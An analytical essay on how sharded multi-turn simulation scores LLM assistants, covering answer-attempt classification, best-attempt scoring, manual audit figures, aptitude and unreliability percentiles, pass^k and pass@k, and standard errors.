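An assistant in sharded simulation can work out the right answer and still score 0, because the scorer only receives replies that the strategy classifier has labelled as answer attempts. Any other reply is not scored, even if a person might find it useful. The score therefore depends on how the classifier's prompt defines an attempt, how accurately GPT-4o-mini applies that definition, and how the program turns several attempts into one score. τ-bench avoids most of these decisions by checking the final state of a database.

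### Seven types of reply

The categories come from Herlihy and colleagues, who in 2024 sorted language models' replies to incomplete questions into seven types. They found that GPT-4 tended to answer directly even when a question lacked necessary details. Laban and Hayashi adapted the list, renaming the direct response "answer attempt". They also changed the miscellaneous category to "discussion", because many replies in their preliminary experiments discussed a problem at length without solving it.

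| Type | What the reply contains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer attempt | A complete answer that software can copy out | The dog is 50 metres away |
| Clarification | One short question about a specific point | How long did the dog run? |
| Interrogation | Several questions | What were its speed, running time and starting point? |
| Discussion | A detailed treatment with no answer, specific question or refusal | An equation for the distance, but no result |
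| Hedging | Several answers, each under a different assumption | 50 metres if it started in the house, 100 if it started in the park |
| Refusal | A refusal with no follow-up question | There isn't enough information |
| Missing | Nothing | (blank) |

The classifier's prompt defines a clarification as a reply of fewer than 100 words with a single specific question, so a long explanation that ends with "What else can I help you with?" is a discussion. A hint about what an answer might look like is not an attempt. The main test for an attempt is whether the conversation could stop there with the user having a final answer. The classifier receives the latest exchange and all the shards, including those the user has not yet revealed, but it does not receive the reference answer.

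Only replies labeled as answer attempts go on to extraction and scoring. The simulated user chooses its next shard without access to the label, so mistaking a clarification for an interrogation doesn't affect the conversation or the score.

The answer extractor, also GPT-4o-mini, has to copy the answer exactly, including any typos. For a long answer, it gives only the opening and closing words, which is enough to locate the passage. If a reply contains several pieces of Python code, it selects the last function in the last code block. An assistant that presents its solution and then adds a simplified variant for illustration could therefore fail because of the variant.

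The program skips both steps for captions and summaries. The assistant has to produce an updated version at every turn, and each whole reply counts as an attempt.

### Right answers that earn nothing

The table applies the written definitions to some possible replies about Jay's snowballs. GPT-4o-mini might not always choose the same labels.

| Reply | Shards left | Label | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
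| "He needs 3 hours." | Melting, sister | Answer attempt | Scores 0, run continues |
| "Divide the target by what he gains each hour." | Sister | Discussion | No score, run continues |
| "If the 20 an hour already allows for melting, 3 hours. If not, 5 hours." | Sister | Hedging | No score, run continues |
| "Does the melting go on the whole time he is building?" | None | Clarification | No score, run ends with 0 |
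| "He needs 5 hours. Do you want to see the steps?" | None | Answer attempt | Scores 100, run ends |

The hedge contains the right answer, but the classifier does not pass it on to the extractor. This rule is reasonable because an assistant could otherwise score by listing every plausible number. But the hedge in the table is more helpful than such a list, because it states which fact decides between 3 and 5 hours, and a person who knows that fact has the answer. Many people would probably accept this reply, yet in sharded simulation it would score 0 if it were the assistant's last. People's judgments of success also differed from the automatic reward in τ-bench.

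The question about melting fails because the assistant asks it after the last shard has been revealed. The run ends when a new turn begins with no shards left, so the simulated user never replies. A real person would say yes and get the answer in the next message. The same question would have done no harm one turn earlier, but the assistant cannot know which reply is its last because it is not told how many shards there are.

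The classifier could reasonably label some replies as either an attempt or a clarification. If the assistant writes "That would be 5 hours if the melting never stops. Is that right?", it gives one number but also asks for confirmation. At the last turn, the score would be 100 or 0 depending on the label.

The opposite problem occurs when a reply looks like a hedge but counts as an attempt. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (Handa and Azad, 2026), which adapts sharded simulation to questions that an assistant answers using retrieved documents, includes an example. The user asked when a particular *Real Housewives* series began but had not yet mentioned any location. The correct answer was 7 October 2008, when the Atlanta series started. The assistant gave the dates for both New York and Atlanta, offered to help further if the user named a city, and put the New York date on the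 line reserved for its answer. The classifier labelled the reply an attempt, and the attempt failed although the reply contained the right date. Two turns later, the user supplied the missing clue, the assistant gave the Atlanta date, and the conversation succeeded.

### Several chances instead of one

A conversation's score is the highest score of any attempt in it. If the assistant makes m attempts with scores s₁ to sₘ, then

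S = max(s₁, …, sₘ)

An assistant that replies to five shards can make five attempts, while in FULL it can make only one. If each attempt had a probability p of being correct and the attempts were independent, the probability of at least one success would be

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ

If an assistant makes three independent attempts, each with a 30% chance of being correct, the chance that at least one is correct is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%. If one correct attempt is enough to score, an assistant could more than double its score just by answering more often.

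Real attempts are not independent, because they share the same missing facts and the same conversation. If "3 hours" is wrong because the user has not mentioned melting, a second attempt before the user mentions it will probably be wrong for the same reason. In the extreme case, an assistant that always solves 30% of the problems and never solves the others still scores 30% with three attempts. Laban and Hayashi also found signs that assistants build on their earlier attempts. On Python functions, database queries and summaries, the first attempt in SHARDED was about as long as an answer in FULL, but answers grew with each attempt. Across the four tasks examined, final answers were 20–300% longer than single-turn answers.

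The chance of success also changes as the assistant learns more facts. Suppose it is 5% at the first attempt, 20% at the second if the first failed, and 60% at the third if both failed. The assistant then succeeds in 1 − 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.40, or about 70%, of conversations, compared with 60% if it had waited and answered only at the end. But if its wrong guesses mislead it and lower the last chance to 40%, it succeeds in only 54% of conversations by guessing. Under this scoring rule, frequent guessing helps only if the guesses do little damage to later answers.

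Laban and Hayashi acknowledge that the rule gives SHARDED an advantage. An attempt can be right before the user has revealed everything because the model memorized the problem in training, guessed the missing detail correctly, or was scored leniently. The rule therefore probably reduces the measured loss.

The program could instead score only the last attempt, or prompt the assistant for a final answer after all shards have been revealed and score only that. The table compares the three rules on four hypothetical runs.

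| What the assistant does | Any attempt | Last attempt | Forced final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers "3 hours", then "5 hours" | 100 | 100 | Probably 100 |
| Answers "5 hours", then changes to "6 hours" | 100 | 0 | Probably 0 |
| Gives the right answer only as part of a hedge | 0 | 0 | Depends on its choice |
| Makes no attempt and ends by asking for confirmation | 0 | 0 | Probably 100 |

Scoring the last attempt would show whether the user is left with a correct answer. The existing conversations cannot show this for right-or-wrong tasks, because each run stops at the first correct attempt, so the last attempt is correct whenever any attempt is. To measure how often assistants abandon a correct answer, the program would have to continue until the user had revealed every shard. Captions and summaries rarely get full marks, so those conversations normally run to the end, and their best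 and last scores can differ.

Forcing a final answer would give SHARDED a single scored attempt, as in FULL, and would no longer penalise an assistant for asking a question at the last turn. However, asking for that answer tells the assistant that it has everything it needs, which people seldom say so clearly. The rule also ignores any wrong answers the user received earlier. RECAP comes closest to this rule, but its final message also repeats all the facts and rejects the earlier solutions.

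Laban and Hayashi describe the classifier as part of SHARDED simulation and do not say whether FULL replies also pass through it. They compare the lengths of extracted answers in all three conditions, so the extractor evidently does process FULL replies. If FULL replies skip the classifier, hedges and mislabelled answers lose points only in SHARDED, and the measured drop in accuracy from FULL to SHARDED is too large. The excess is probably small, since an assistant that has the whole problem has little reason to hedge.

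The other detail is how to score a conversation with no attempts, since the rule of taking the highest score doesn't cover that case. Handa and Azad, who adopted the rule, give such conversations 0. Leaving them out of the average would let an assistant raise its score by never answering difficult problems.

### The manual audit

Laban and Hayashi read a sample of SHARDED conversations from the four right-or-wrong tasks to find out how often the software makes mistakes. The table gives the percentage of cases that passed each check. A case is a whole conversation in the last row and a single message in the other rows.

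| Check | All four | Software calls | Python | Arithmetic | Databases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's message reveals exactly one full shard | 96.0 | 98.3 | 94.9 | 93.4 | 100 |
| User's message fits the conversation | 98.4 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 98.3 | 98.6 |
| Reply has the correct label | 95.2 | 94.7 | 95.5 | 95.6 | 94.7 |
| Extracted answer is correct | 97.0 | 100 | 93.4 | 98.4 | 100 |
| Conversation is valid despite any errors | 97.8 | 100 | 96.0 | 96.0 | 100 |

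The sample size is unclear. The description of the audit gives 200 conversations, the caption of its table 100, and the main text "several hundred". Neither exactly 100 nor exactly 200 conversations can yield a valid share of 97.8%. Two invalid conversations out of about 90 would, as would four out of about 180, and both sample sizes fit the 96.0% for Python and arithmetic (24 out of 25, or 48 out of 50).

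With so few failures, the true rate is uncertain. Two out of 90 is compatible with a rate of up to about 8%, and four out of 180 with up to about 6%. The average score on these tasks fell by about 35 points from FULL to SHARDED. Even if the rate were 8% and every error counted against the assistant, software errors would account for less than a quarter of that drop.

Label accuracy was 95.2%, yet 97.8% of conversations were valid. If errors were independent, a conversation with five replies would have a 0.952⁵, or about 78%, chance of having every label correct, so more than a fifth of such conversations would contain a wrong label. Most of these errors must therefore have had no effect on the outcome.

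The 95.2% figure is a poor measure of missed attempts because it counts every confusion among the seven types equally. The audit also started from the classifier's labels, and a reviewer is more likely to accept a doubtful label than to choose it independently. The results are averages over assistants, so they would not show whether the classifier makes more errors on one assistant's style, such as ending every answer with a question.

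The audit counts a conversation as valid if the software followed its own rules, so it does not test whether the rules are fair. For example, if an assistant gives "5 hours" inside a hedge and scores 0, the label is correct under those rules and the conversation counts as valid.

### When a missed attempt changes the result

Whether a wrong label matters depends on whether the reply contained the right answer and whether another turn follows:

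- The classifier misses a wrong attempt. The score stays the same, because the attempt would have earned 0 anyway, and the simulated user's behaviour doesn't depend on the label.
- It misses a correct attempt while shards remain. The conversation continues, and the assistant can still succeed by repeating its answer.
- It misses a correct attempt after the last shard. The run ends, and the assistant loses the points.
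- It labels something else as an attempt. This makes no difference if the extracted text is wrong. If the extractor happens to copy "5 hours" out of a hedge, however, the run ends with a score of 100.

Extraction errors work the same way. Laban and Hayashi saw conversations in which the extractor made a mistake when extracting a wrong attempt but later copied the right answer correctly.

The size of the loss follows from three quantities. Let q be the share of runs in which the assistant gives a correct answer, e the probability that the software misses it, and r the probability that a later reply repairs the miss. Then

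loss = q × e × (1 − r)

Suppose an assistant gives the right answer in 60% of runs and the software misses 5% of these answers. If shards remain and the assistant successfully repeats a missed answer four times out of five, its measured accuracy falls by 60 × 0.05 × 0.2, or 0.6 points. If it always waits for the last shard before answering, it has no chance to repeat a missed answer, and its measured accuracy falls by 3 points. Software errors therefore lower the score more for an assistant that waits until it has all the facts, even if it is just as good at solving the problems.

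### Early and late first attempts

Despite this disadvantage, assistants that wait seem to do better. Laban and Hayashi divided conversations into five groups by how far they had progressed when the assistant made its first attempt. The scores are averages over the fifteen models.

| First attempt | Average score |
|---|---|
| In the first fifth of the conversation | 30.9 |
| In the second fifth | 40.5 |
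| In the third fifth | 51.7 |
| In the fourth fifth | 60.4 |
| In the last fifth | 64.4 |

GPT-4o's score rose from 36.0 in the first group to 90.4 in the last. Some models did worse in the last group than in the fourth: OLMo-2-13B fell from 47.3 to 26.4, DeepSeek-R1 from 66.4 to 50.2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro slightly, from 64.6 to 63.8. Every model still scored higher in the last group than in the first.

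The analysis covers only the Python function and arithmetic tasks. In the other four tasks, models usually attempted an answer in the first turn, so there were too few later attempts to compare. This always happens with captions and summaries, because every reply counts as an attempt.

The pattern fits Laban and Hayashi's view that early guesses mislead the assistant, but it is only a correlation, because nobody randomly assigned assistants to answer early or late. An assistant is more likely to guess when an arithmetic problem seems complete than when it has an obvious gap to ask about. Problems that seem complete may also be harder to get right in conversation, whatever the assistant does first.

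The grouping may also create part of the pattern. Laban and Hayashi group runs by how far into the conversation the first attempt came, as a percentage of the conversation's turns. If they counted only turns that took place, a run whose first attempt was correct would always fall in the last group, because the run ended with that attempt. The earlier groups would then contain only runs whose first attempt failed. If they counted all the turns that the shards allowed for, this problem would not arise.

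Conversations without any answer attempt have no first attempt, so they don't belong to any group. Leaving them out makes waiting look safer than it is, because an assistant that waits too long scores 0. A conversation also moves to a later group if the classifier mislabels an early wrong answer as discussion.

In another comparison, Laban and Hayashi avoided the problem of unequal difficulty by sorting each model's ten runs on each instruction by the average length of the assistant's replies. Scores fell from 55.3 for the shortest fifth to 42.5 for the longest on Python functions, and from 43.8 to 31.3 on database queries. Runs with shorter replies also scored higher in three of the other four tasks, but on calls to software tools the score rose from 41.5 to 50.8 as replies got longer. Longer replies leave more room for unsupported assumptions, but failure could also raise the average length,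 because a failing run continues for longer and later answers tend to be longer.

A direct test of the effect of waiting would take a conversation at the point of the first attempt, replace that reply with a question, and compare how the two versions continue. The closest evidence so far comes from Chen and colleagues, who trained models to wait for missing facts and removed most of the accuracy loss on arithmetic. Their experiment cannot isolate the effect of waiting because the training also targeted the models' final answers.

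### Attempts when the assistant can look things up

How often assistants attempt an answer depends strongly on the task. Handa and Azad used 750 questions that require combining several facts, such as the one about the *Real Housewives*. They tested ten language models in 1.5 million conversations, both without search and with seven search methods that retrieved passages from a fixed collection before each reply.

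They kept the seven reply types but replaced the language model that extracts answers with a fixed program. The assistant was instructed to put any answer on a separate last line beginning with "Answer:", which the program read. This removes one source of error but relies on the assistant to follow the format. In the *Real Housewives* conversation, it wrote "Answer: Unknown" under its clarifying questions, although it had been instructed to leave out the line in such cases. The classifier still labelled those replies clarifications, so the program did not score them.

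With search, 44.2% of the assistants' replies in SHARDED were answer attempts, 40.7% were clarifications and 9.0% were discussions. The other four types, including hedges, together made up 6.1%. For these figures, the search program used everything the user had said so far, but they hardly changed when it used only the latest message.

The many clarifications do not necessarily mean that newer models have learned to wait. When a simulated user opens by asking when "a certain series" started, the assistant has almost nothing to guess from. The instructions also said that the assistant could ask for clarification, a hint that Laban and Hayashi left out of their main experiment. Because the percentages are shares of replies, they do not show how many conversations ended without an answer attempt.

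The loss from FULL to SHARDED was 11.7% when the search used all the user's messages and 16.3% when it used only the latest. Both are well below the 39% in the original experiment, but the tasks and scoring are different. Handa and Azad used F1, which gives partial credit when some of an answer's words match the reference. To check whether this distorted the result, they had GPT-4o-mini judge the meaning of answers from three of the models. The average loss was 3.8 points by this measure and 4.1 by F1, so differences in wording did not cause the loss.

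Missing evidence explains only part of the loss. Handa and Azad selected pairs of FULL and SHARDED conversations in which the search had found every passage needed for the answer. In these pairs, the average score still fell from 73.7 in FULL to 62.1 in SHARDED.

For some search methods, SHARDED scores were higher than CONCAT scores. The largest difference was with BM25, a method that matches the exact words of a query. The average score with BM25 fell by 11.7 points from FULL to CONCAT, then rose by 5.2 from CONCAT to SHARDED. Handa and Azad attribute the rise to the repeated searches in SHARDED, which found 35.3% of the relevant passages, compared with 18.6% for the single search in CONCAT. But the assistant also had several attempts at the answer in SHARDED, and the experiment does not separate the two effects.

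The results without any search suggest that the extra attempts can raise scores. Llama-3.1-8B scored 7.1 in CONCAT and 11.1 in SHARDED, and GPT-4o-mini scored 21.5 and 24.2. The extra attempts plausibly explain these gains, although Llama-3.1-8B may also have had trouble with CONCAT's bulleted list, since it scored 10.6 in FULL. For all ten models together, the SHARDED score was 1.5 points lower than the CONCAT score, so the extra attempts did not make up for the accuracy lost in conversation.

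### Rewarding assistants for holding back

Because only the best attempt counts, a wrong answer has no direct cost in sharded simulation. Real users, by contrast, may act on a wrong answer or have to spend time checking it. Suppose a different rule gave 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for holding back, and −λ for a wrong answer. An assistant with probability p of being right would gain from answering only if

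p − λ(1 − p) > 0, or p > λ / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1, the assistant should answer only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. With λ = 0, as in sharded simulation, it should answer if it has any chance of being right, unless the guess would harm its later replies.

Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, trained a model with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out replies and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. They rewarded the model for correct answers and for abstaining when the conversation did not yet contain enough information to solve the problem. Training began with instructions split into few shards and moved on to more shards as the model improved.

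On the sharded benchmark, the model's performance rose from 62.6% to 75.1%, and its rate of calibrated abstention (not answering when the problem cannot yet be solved) rose from 33.5% to 73.4%. The benchmark gives no points for abstaining, so the rise in performance must come from better answers. This fits the idea that early guesses do harm, but the training also rewarded accuracy directly, so the totals do not show how much each reward contributed.

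Training can also make a model too cautious. Chen and colleagues found that models tended to hold back too much after the first stage of their method, and they relied on the second stage to correct this. In sharded simulation, a model that is still asking questions after the last shard scores 0, which penalises excessive caution at the end of a conversation. A measure that counted only abstentions on unsolvable questions would give a perfect score to a model that never answered anything.

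## Averaging repeated runs, and what the spread between them means

The same assistant can solve the snowball problem in one run and fail in the next, because the assistant and the simulated user both choose their words partly at random. Averaging over several runs gives a steadier score but hides whether the assistant fails on the same problems each time. An assistant that scores 60% might always solve six problems out of ten and never solve the other four, or it might solve every problem in 60% of runs. The difference matters to users after a failure, because starting a new conversation is worth trying if the assistant usually solves that problem but pointless if it never does.

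### Mean performance, aptitude and unreliability

To describe this difference, Laban and Hayashi calculate two numbers in addition to the mean performance, P̄. If S stands for the scores from repeated runs of one instruction, they are

A = P₉₀(S)

U = P₉₀(S) − P₁₀(S)

P₉₀ and P₁₀ are the 90th and 10th percentiles of the scores. Aptitude (A) is the score the assistant reaches in its best runs, and unreliability (U) is the gap between its scores in good and bad runs. Laban and Hayashi calculate all three for each instruction, then average them over instructions.

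With ten runs per instruction, aptitude was 16% lower in SHARDED than in FULL, and unreliability was 112% higher. The table gives the rounded averages over the fifteen models, in points.

| Condition | Aptitude (90th percentile) | 10th percentile | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| FULL | 76 | 53 | 24 |
| CONCAT | 75 | 49 | 26 |
| SHARDED | 65 | 15 | 50 |

In conversation, good runs scored about 12 points lower and bad runs about 38 points lower. Laban and Hayashi conclude that assistants do badly in conversation mainly because they become unreliable, and only slightly because they lose aptitude.

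### Three ways to fall from 90% to 60%

An appendix to Laban and Hayashi's paper illustrates the distinction with ten imaginary instructions, each run ten times. In FULL, the assistant solves nine of them in every run and the tenth in none. Its mean and its aptitude are both 90, and its unreliability is 0. The mean could then fall to 60 in SHARDED in any of these ways:

| Result in SHARDED | Mean | Aptitude | Unreliability |
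|---|---|---|---|
| Six instructions always solved, four never | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Nine instructions solved in six or seven runs, one never | 60 | 90 | 90 |
| Three always solved, five solved in six runs, two never | 60 | 80 | 50 |

(The paper prints 60 for the last unreliability value. Five instructions have a gap of 100 and five have none, so the average is 50.)

Laban and Hayashi consider the mixed case in the last row closest to what they observed. Real assistants give mixed results on some instructions, and on right-or-wrong tasks aptitude and unreliability then depend heavily on the mean. The two measures seem to change independently in the example because it starts with an assistant that never gives mixed results on any instruction.

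### Percentiles when every score is 0 or 100

In four of the six tasks, a run scores either 0 or 100, so the number of successes, c, fully describes the scores from ten runs of an instruction. Percentiles are found by sorting the ten scores from lowest to highest and interpolating linearly between them, the default in common statistical software. The 90th percentile then lies a tenth of the way from the ninth score to the tenth, and the 10th percentile lies nine tenths of the way from the first score to the second.

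If the assistant solves the snowball problem once, the ninth score is 0 and the tenth is 100, so its aptitude is 10. If it solves the problem twice, both scores are 100, so its aptitude is 100.

| Successes in ten runs | Mean | Aptitude | Unreliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 to 8 | 20 to 80 | 100 | 100 |
| 9 | 90 | 100 | 10 |
| 10 | 100 | 100 | 0 |

Laban and Hayashi's formulas do not include an interpolation rule, but their published figures fit this one. In their temperature experiment, average unreliability takes values such as 2.8, 5.8, 6.8 and 9.5, which are multiples of 0.25 rounded to one decimal place. Averaging over 40 right-or-wrong instructions would produce steps of this size if a single instruction can contribute 10 points, because 10 / 40 = 0.25. If each instruction could contribute only 0 or 100, the steps would be 2.5 points.

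If an assistant solves a problem in all ten FULL runs but in only two of ten SHARDED runs, its mean performance falls by 80 points. Its aptitude stays at 100, and its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. By these two measures, the entire loss is due to unreliability, even though "best-case performance" here means succeeding in a fifth of the runs. If the assistant solved the problem in only one SHARDED run, its aptitude would be 10.

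The mean also affects the unreliability one should expect. If an assistant solves an instruction with probability p in each run, independently of the other runs, then c follows a binomial distribution and

E[U] = 100 × P(2 ≤ c ≤ 8) + 10 × [P(c = 1) + P(c = 9)]

For p = 0.9, the probability of eight or fewer successes is 26.4% and the probability of exactly nine is 38.7%. The expected unreliability is therefore 26.4 + 3.9, or about 30. The table gives the values for other success rates.

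| True success rate | Expected aptitude | Expected unreliability |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 100 | 12 |
| 90% | 100 | 30 |
| 80% | 100 | 65 |
| 60% | 100 | 96 |
| 30% | 86 | 86 |
| 10% | 30 | 30 |

A fall in the success rate from 90% to 60% more than triples the expected unreliability, even if nothing else changes. On the four right-or-wrong tasks, the average score fell from about 84 in FULL to about 50 in SHARDED, so a large rise in unreliability was likely in any case. The 112% rise in unreliability is therefore, to a considerable extent, the 39% loss measured differently rather than a second finding.

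The same arithmetic may explain two patterns that Laban and Hayashi point out. In FULL and CONCAT, the models with the highest aptitude were also the most reliable, as one would expect when success rates approach 100%. In SHARDED, strong and weak models were about equally unreliable. Expected unreliability varies only from 86 to 98 for success rates between 30% and 70%, so it would differ little between models in that range.

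Captions and summaries have continuous scores and are largely free of this problem, but the published averages combine all six tasks.

### Fewer runs and partial credit

Aptitude and unreliability also depend on the number of runs. *ERGO* (2025), which proposes resetting conversations to improve accuracy, uses the same percentiles with three runs instead of ten, mostly on right-or-wrong tasks. With linear interpolation, one success in three gives an aptitude of 80, and either one or two successes give an unreliability of 80. At a success rate of 90%, the expected unreliability is about 22 with three runs and 30 with ten. At 60%, it is about 58 with three runs and 96 with ten. Unreliability scores from three runs are therefore not directly comparable with scores from ten.

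Handa and Azad applied the measures to five runs scored with F1, which gives partial credit. When the assistants could not search, aptitude fell from FULL to SHARDED and unreliability stayed about the same. When they could search, aptitude held up but unreliability rose sharply. Handa and Azad interpret the first pattern as a uniform decline and the second as an increase in the number of bad runs.

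Part of the contrast could again come from the mean. Short answers often match the reference completely or not at all, so many F1 scores are close to 0 or 100. A fall from a high mean therefore widens the gap between good and bad runs, but the scores without search were already low, and a further fall from a low mean does not widen it.

### What the spread still shows

For right-or-wrong tasks with ten runs, average unreliability is roughly the percentage of instructions that the assistant solved in two to eight of them. A low mean alone doesn't show whether any such instructions exist. If SHARDED had made some problems unsolvable and left the others alone, the mean would have fallen but unreliability would not have risen.

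The gradual-sharding experiment gives the clearest evidence that this did not happen. When GPT-4o received the instructions in eight messages instead of one, its unreliability rose to 71, but its aptitude fell only from 100 to 90. The tasks were evidently all marked right or wrong, because an aptitude of 100 would be impossible if the set included captions or summaries. GPT-4o therefore had mixed results on about seven in ten of the instructions, but it solved nearly all the instructions at least some of the time.

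The failures are therefore spread over many instructions and vary from run to run. This supports one of Laban and Hayashi's recommendations, that users start a new conversation with the same information if the first one goes badly. Users can follow this advice only if they can tell when an answer is wrong.

### Succeeding every time or at least once

Two other measures describe consistency on right-or-wrong tasks without percentiles. One is τ-bench's pass^k, the probability of success in all of k runs. The other, pass@k, comes from research on code generation and is the probability that at least one of k runs succeeds. If an agent succeeds in cᵢ of n runs of task i, and there are N tasks, Yao and colleagues estimate the two as

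pass^k = (1/N) Σᵢ C(cᵢ, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − (1/N) Σᵢ C(n − cᵢ, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items out of a.

Suppose an agent succeeds in six of ten runs of one task. There are 120 ways to pick three of the ten runs. All three runs succeed in 20 of them, so pass^3 is 20 / 120, or 0.17. All three fail in 4 of them, so pass@3 is 1 − 4 / 120, or 0.97. Cubing the observed success rate would give 0.6³ = 0.22 for pass^3. This shortcut overestimates pass^3 on average, because an observed rate that is too high raises the cube more than a rate that is too low by the same amount lowers it.

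For k = 1, both measures equal the mean. With more runs, they separate the two assistants from the start of this section:

| Assistant with a mean of 60% | pass^3 | pass@3 | pass^8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solves every task in 60% of runs | 22% | 94% | 2% |
| Always solves 60% of tasks, never the rest | 60% | 60% | 60% |

Real agents fall in between. In τ-bench's retail domain, GPT-4o succeeded in about 61% of runs, and its pass^8 was just under 25%. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, pass^8 would have been about 2%. So it must have handled some tasks correctly nearly every time and others much less reliably.

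Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, found similar gaps for agents that repair software without any simulated user. They ran 500 tasks ten times each. One agent, based on DeepSWE-preview, had a mean of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. A stronger agent, based on Devstral-2, had a mean of 63.5%, a pass@5 of 76.2% and a pass^5 of 49.1%.

The relevant measure depends on whether anyone can use a second attempt. A programmer can have an agent write five versions of a function and keep the one that passes the tests, so pass@5 describes a real benefit. A customer like Mei Davis has one conversation, and if the agent exchanges the wrong item, a better run elsewhere does not help her. For the company, pass^k is the chance that k customers with the same request all get the right result. It falls quickly as k grows, and even an agent that succeeds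 in 95% of runs on every task has a pass^8 of only 66%, so a pass^k figure means little without the value of k.

These measures give a simpler version of aptitude and unreliability. In *Free to Look, Free to Reason*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested language models that search for the causes of failures in large software systems. They ran some configurations three times and counted the cases solved at least once (aptitude) and those solved in some runs but not all (unreliability). These are pass@3 and the difference between pass@3 and pass^3. Neither requires interpolation, although both still depend on the number of runs.

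Bi and colleagues found that a stronger model mainly improved reliability, while letting the model investigate over several turns mainly improved aptitude. In sharded simulation, several turns made models less reliable, and stronger models were about as unreliable as weak ones. These results are compatible because the turns served different purposes. Bi and colleagues' models had the whole task from the start and used the turns to look up data, so they did not have to guess what a user would say next.

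### How much error averaging removes

Running each task more often makes a benchmark score more precise, but only up to a point. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the error into prediction noise, which arises because a model gives different answers to the same question, and data noise, which arises because another equally good set of questions would have been somewhat easier or harder than the benchmark's.

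If pᵢ is the probability of success on task i, the standard error of the mean over N tasks with n runs each is

SE = √{ [Var(pᵢ) + (average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)) / n] / N }

The first term in the square brackets is data noise and the second is prediction noise. Only the prediction noise is divided by n. The table shows the standard error in percentage points for three sets of 100 tasks, all with a mean of 60%.

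| Success rates of the 100 tasks | 1 run each | 10 runs each | 100 runs each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every task | 4.9 | 1.5 | 0.5 |
| 90% on half, 30% on the other half | 4.9 | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| 100% on 60 tasks, 0% on 40 | 4.9 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

With one run per task, the standard error is the same for all three sets. Averaging repeated runs reduces it a great deal if every task is equally uncertain, but not at all if each task always has the same outcome.

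The table treats the tasks as a sample of a larger set. If only these 100 tasks matter, there is no data noise, and the standard error in the last row is 0. Wang's example of such a case is a driving theory test whose questions are all published. Most benchmarks are meant to show how well an agent handles other tasks too, such as returns other than Mei Davis's, so their standard errors usually have to include data noise.

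To calculate the standard error from results, one first averages the runs of each task and then measures how much these task averages P̄ᵢ differ from the overall mean P̄:

SE = √[ Σᵢ (P̄ᵢ − P̄)² / (N(N − 1)) ]

This covers both kinds of noise. A common mistake is to treat all 1,000 conversations as independent, which gives a standard error of 1.5 points for every set in the table. If 60 tasks always succeed and 40 always fail, the correct standard error is more than three times as large. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluation results, warns of errors of this size, citing Miller (2024). According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that typical evaluation pipelines report standard errors 40–60% too small, so the correct values would be 1.7 to 2.5 times those reported.

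Published pass^k values reveal how much repetition can help. The probability of two successes on task i is pᵢ², so for a single run

prediction variance = pass^1 − pass^2

data variance = pass^2 − (pass^1)²

If an agent has a mean of 60% and a pass^2 of 50%, the prediction variance is 0.10 and the data variance is 0.14, so more of the noise comes from differences between tasks than from differences between runs of the same task. With 100 tasks, even an unlimited number of runs would leave a standard error of √(0.14 / 100), or 3.7 points.

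Some researchers report only the variation from run to run. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the scores of ten complete runs by the same agent differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the agent and its settings, and the variation persisted at temperature 0. Qwen3-32B, for example, scored between 21.4% and 26.4% with one set of tools, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. That standard deviation measures only prediction noise. At a mean of 23.9% on 500 tasks, the total standard error of one run is about 1.9 points, so data noise contributes about 1.3. Averaging ten runs reduces the total to about 1.4 points, and more runs cannot reduce it below 1.3.

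For a fixed number of conversations, adding new tasks makes the estimated mean at least as precise as repeating the same tasks does. With a mean of 60%, 1,000 different tasks run once each give a standard error of 1.5 points whatever the mix of easy and hard tasks, while 100 tasks run ten times each give between 1.5 and 4.9 points, depending on that mix. But a new task takes far more work than another run, because people have to prepare and check it. Repeated runs are also the only way to measure consistency.

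The formulas assume that tasks are independent, which is doubtful in τ-bench. All the retail tasks share one policy, so an agent that misreads the rule on exchanges may fail many of them for the same reason. The usual remedy is to treat related tasks as a cluster. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) gives Miller's formula for this, which adds the covariance between tasks in the same cluster:

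SE_clustered = √[ SE² + (1/N²) Σ_c Σᵢ Σ_{j≠i} (s_{i,c} − s̄)(s_{j,c} − s̄) ]

Here s_{i,c} is the score of task i in cluster c and s̄ is the overall mean. If tasks in a cluster tend to succeed or fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. The method needs several clusters, so a benchmark with a single invented shop cannot show how much results would vary between shops.

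### Errors that more runs cannot remove

Extra runs average out random variation in both the assistant and the simulated user, but they do not correct for consistent differences between the simulated user and real people. In the study by Zhou, Sun and colleagues, GPT-5.2's success rate was 14 points higher with the most favourable simulated user than with people. Running that simulation a hundred times as often would narrow the error bar and make the score look more trustworthy, but would not bring it closer to the result with people.

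Repeating runs is also an inefficient way to find where an agent fails. Nakash, Kour and Anaby-Tavor (2026), in *Efficient Agent Evaluation via Diversity-Guided User Simulation*, point out that ordinary simulated users mostly give likely, cooperative replies, so new runs tend to resemble old ones. Their method, DIVERT, saves the state of a conversation before each user message. A language model picks a point where a different reply might change what the agent does and writes three alternatives. DIVERT then continues the conversation from that point with the alternative least similar to the original message.

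They tested GPT-OSS-120B as the agent on τ-bench's airline tasks and counted the tasks on which it failed at least once:

| Conversations per task | Tasks with a failure | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 2 complete runs | 37 | 388,000 |
| 4 complete runs | 40 | 715,000 |
| 6 complete runs | 40 | 1.1 million |
| 2 complete runs and 4 branches | 43 | 1.0 million |
| 6 complete runs and 8 branches | 46 | 2.3 million |

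Going from four to six complete runs exposed no additional failing tasks. Two runs with four branches exposed three more failing tasks than six complete runs did, at slightly lower cost.

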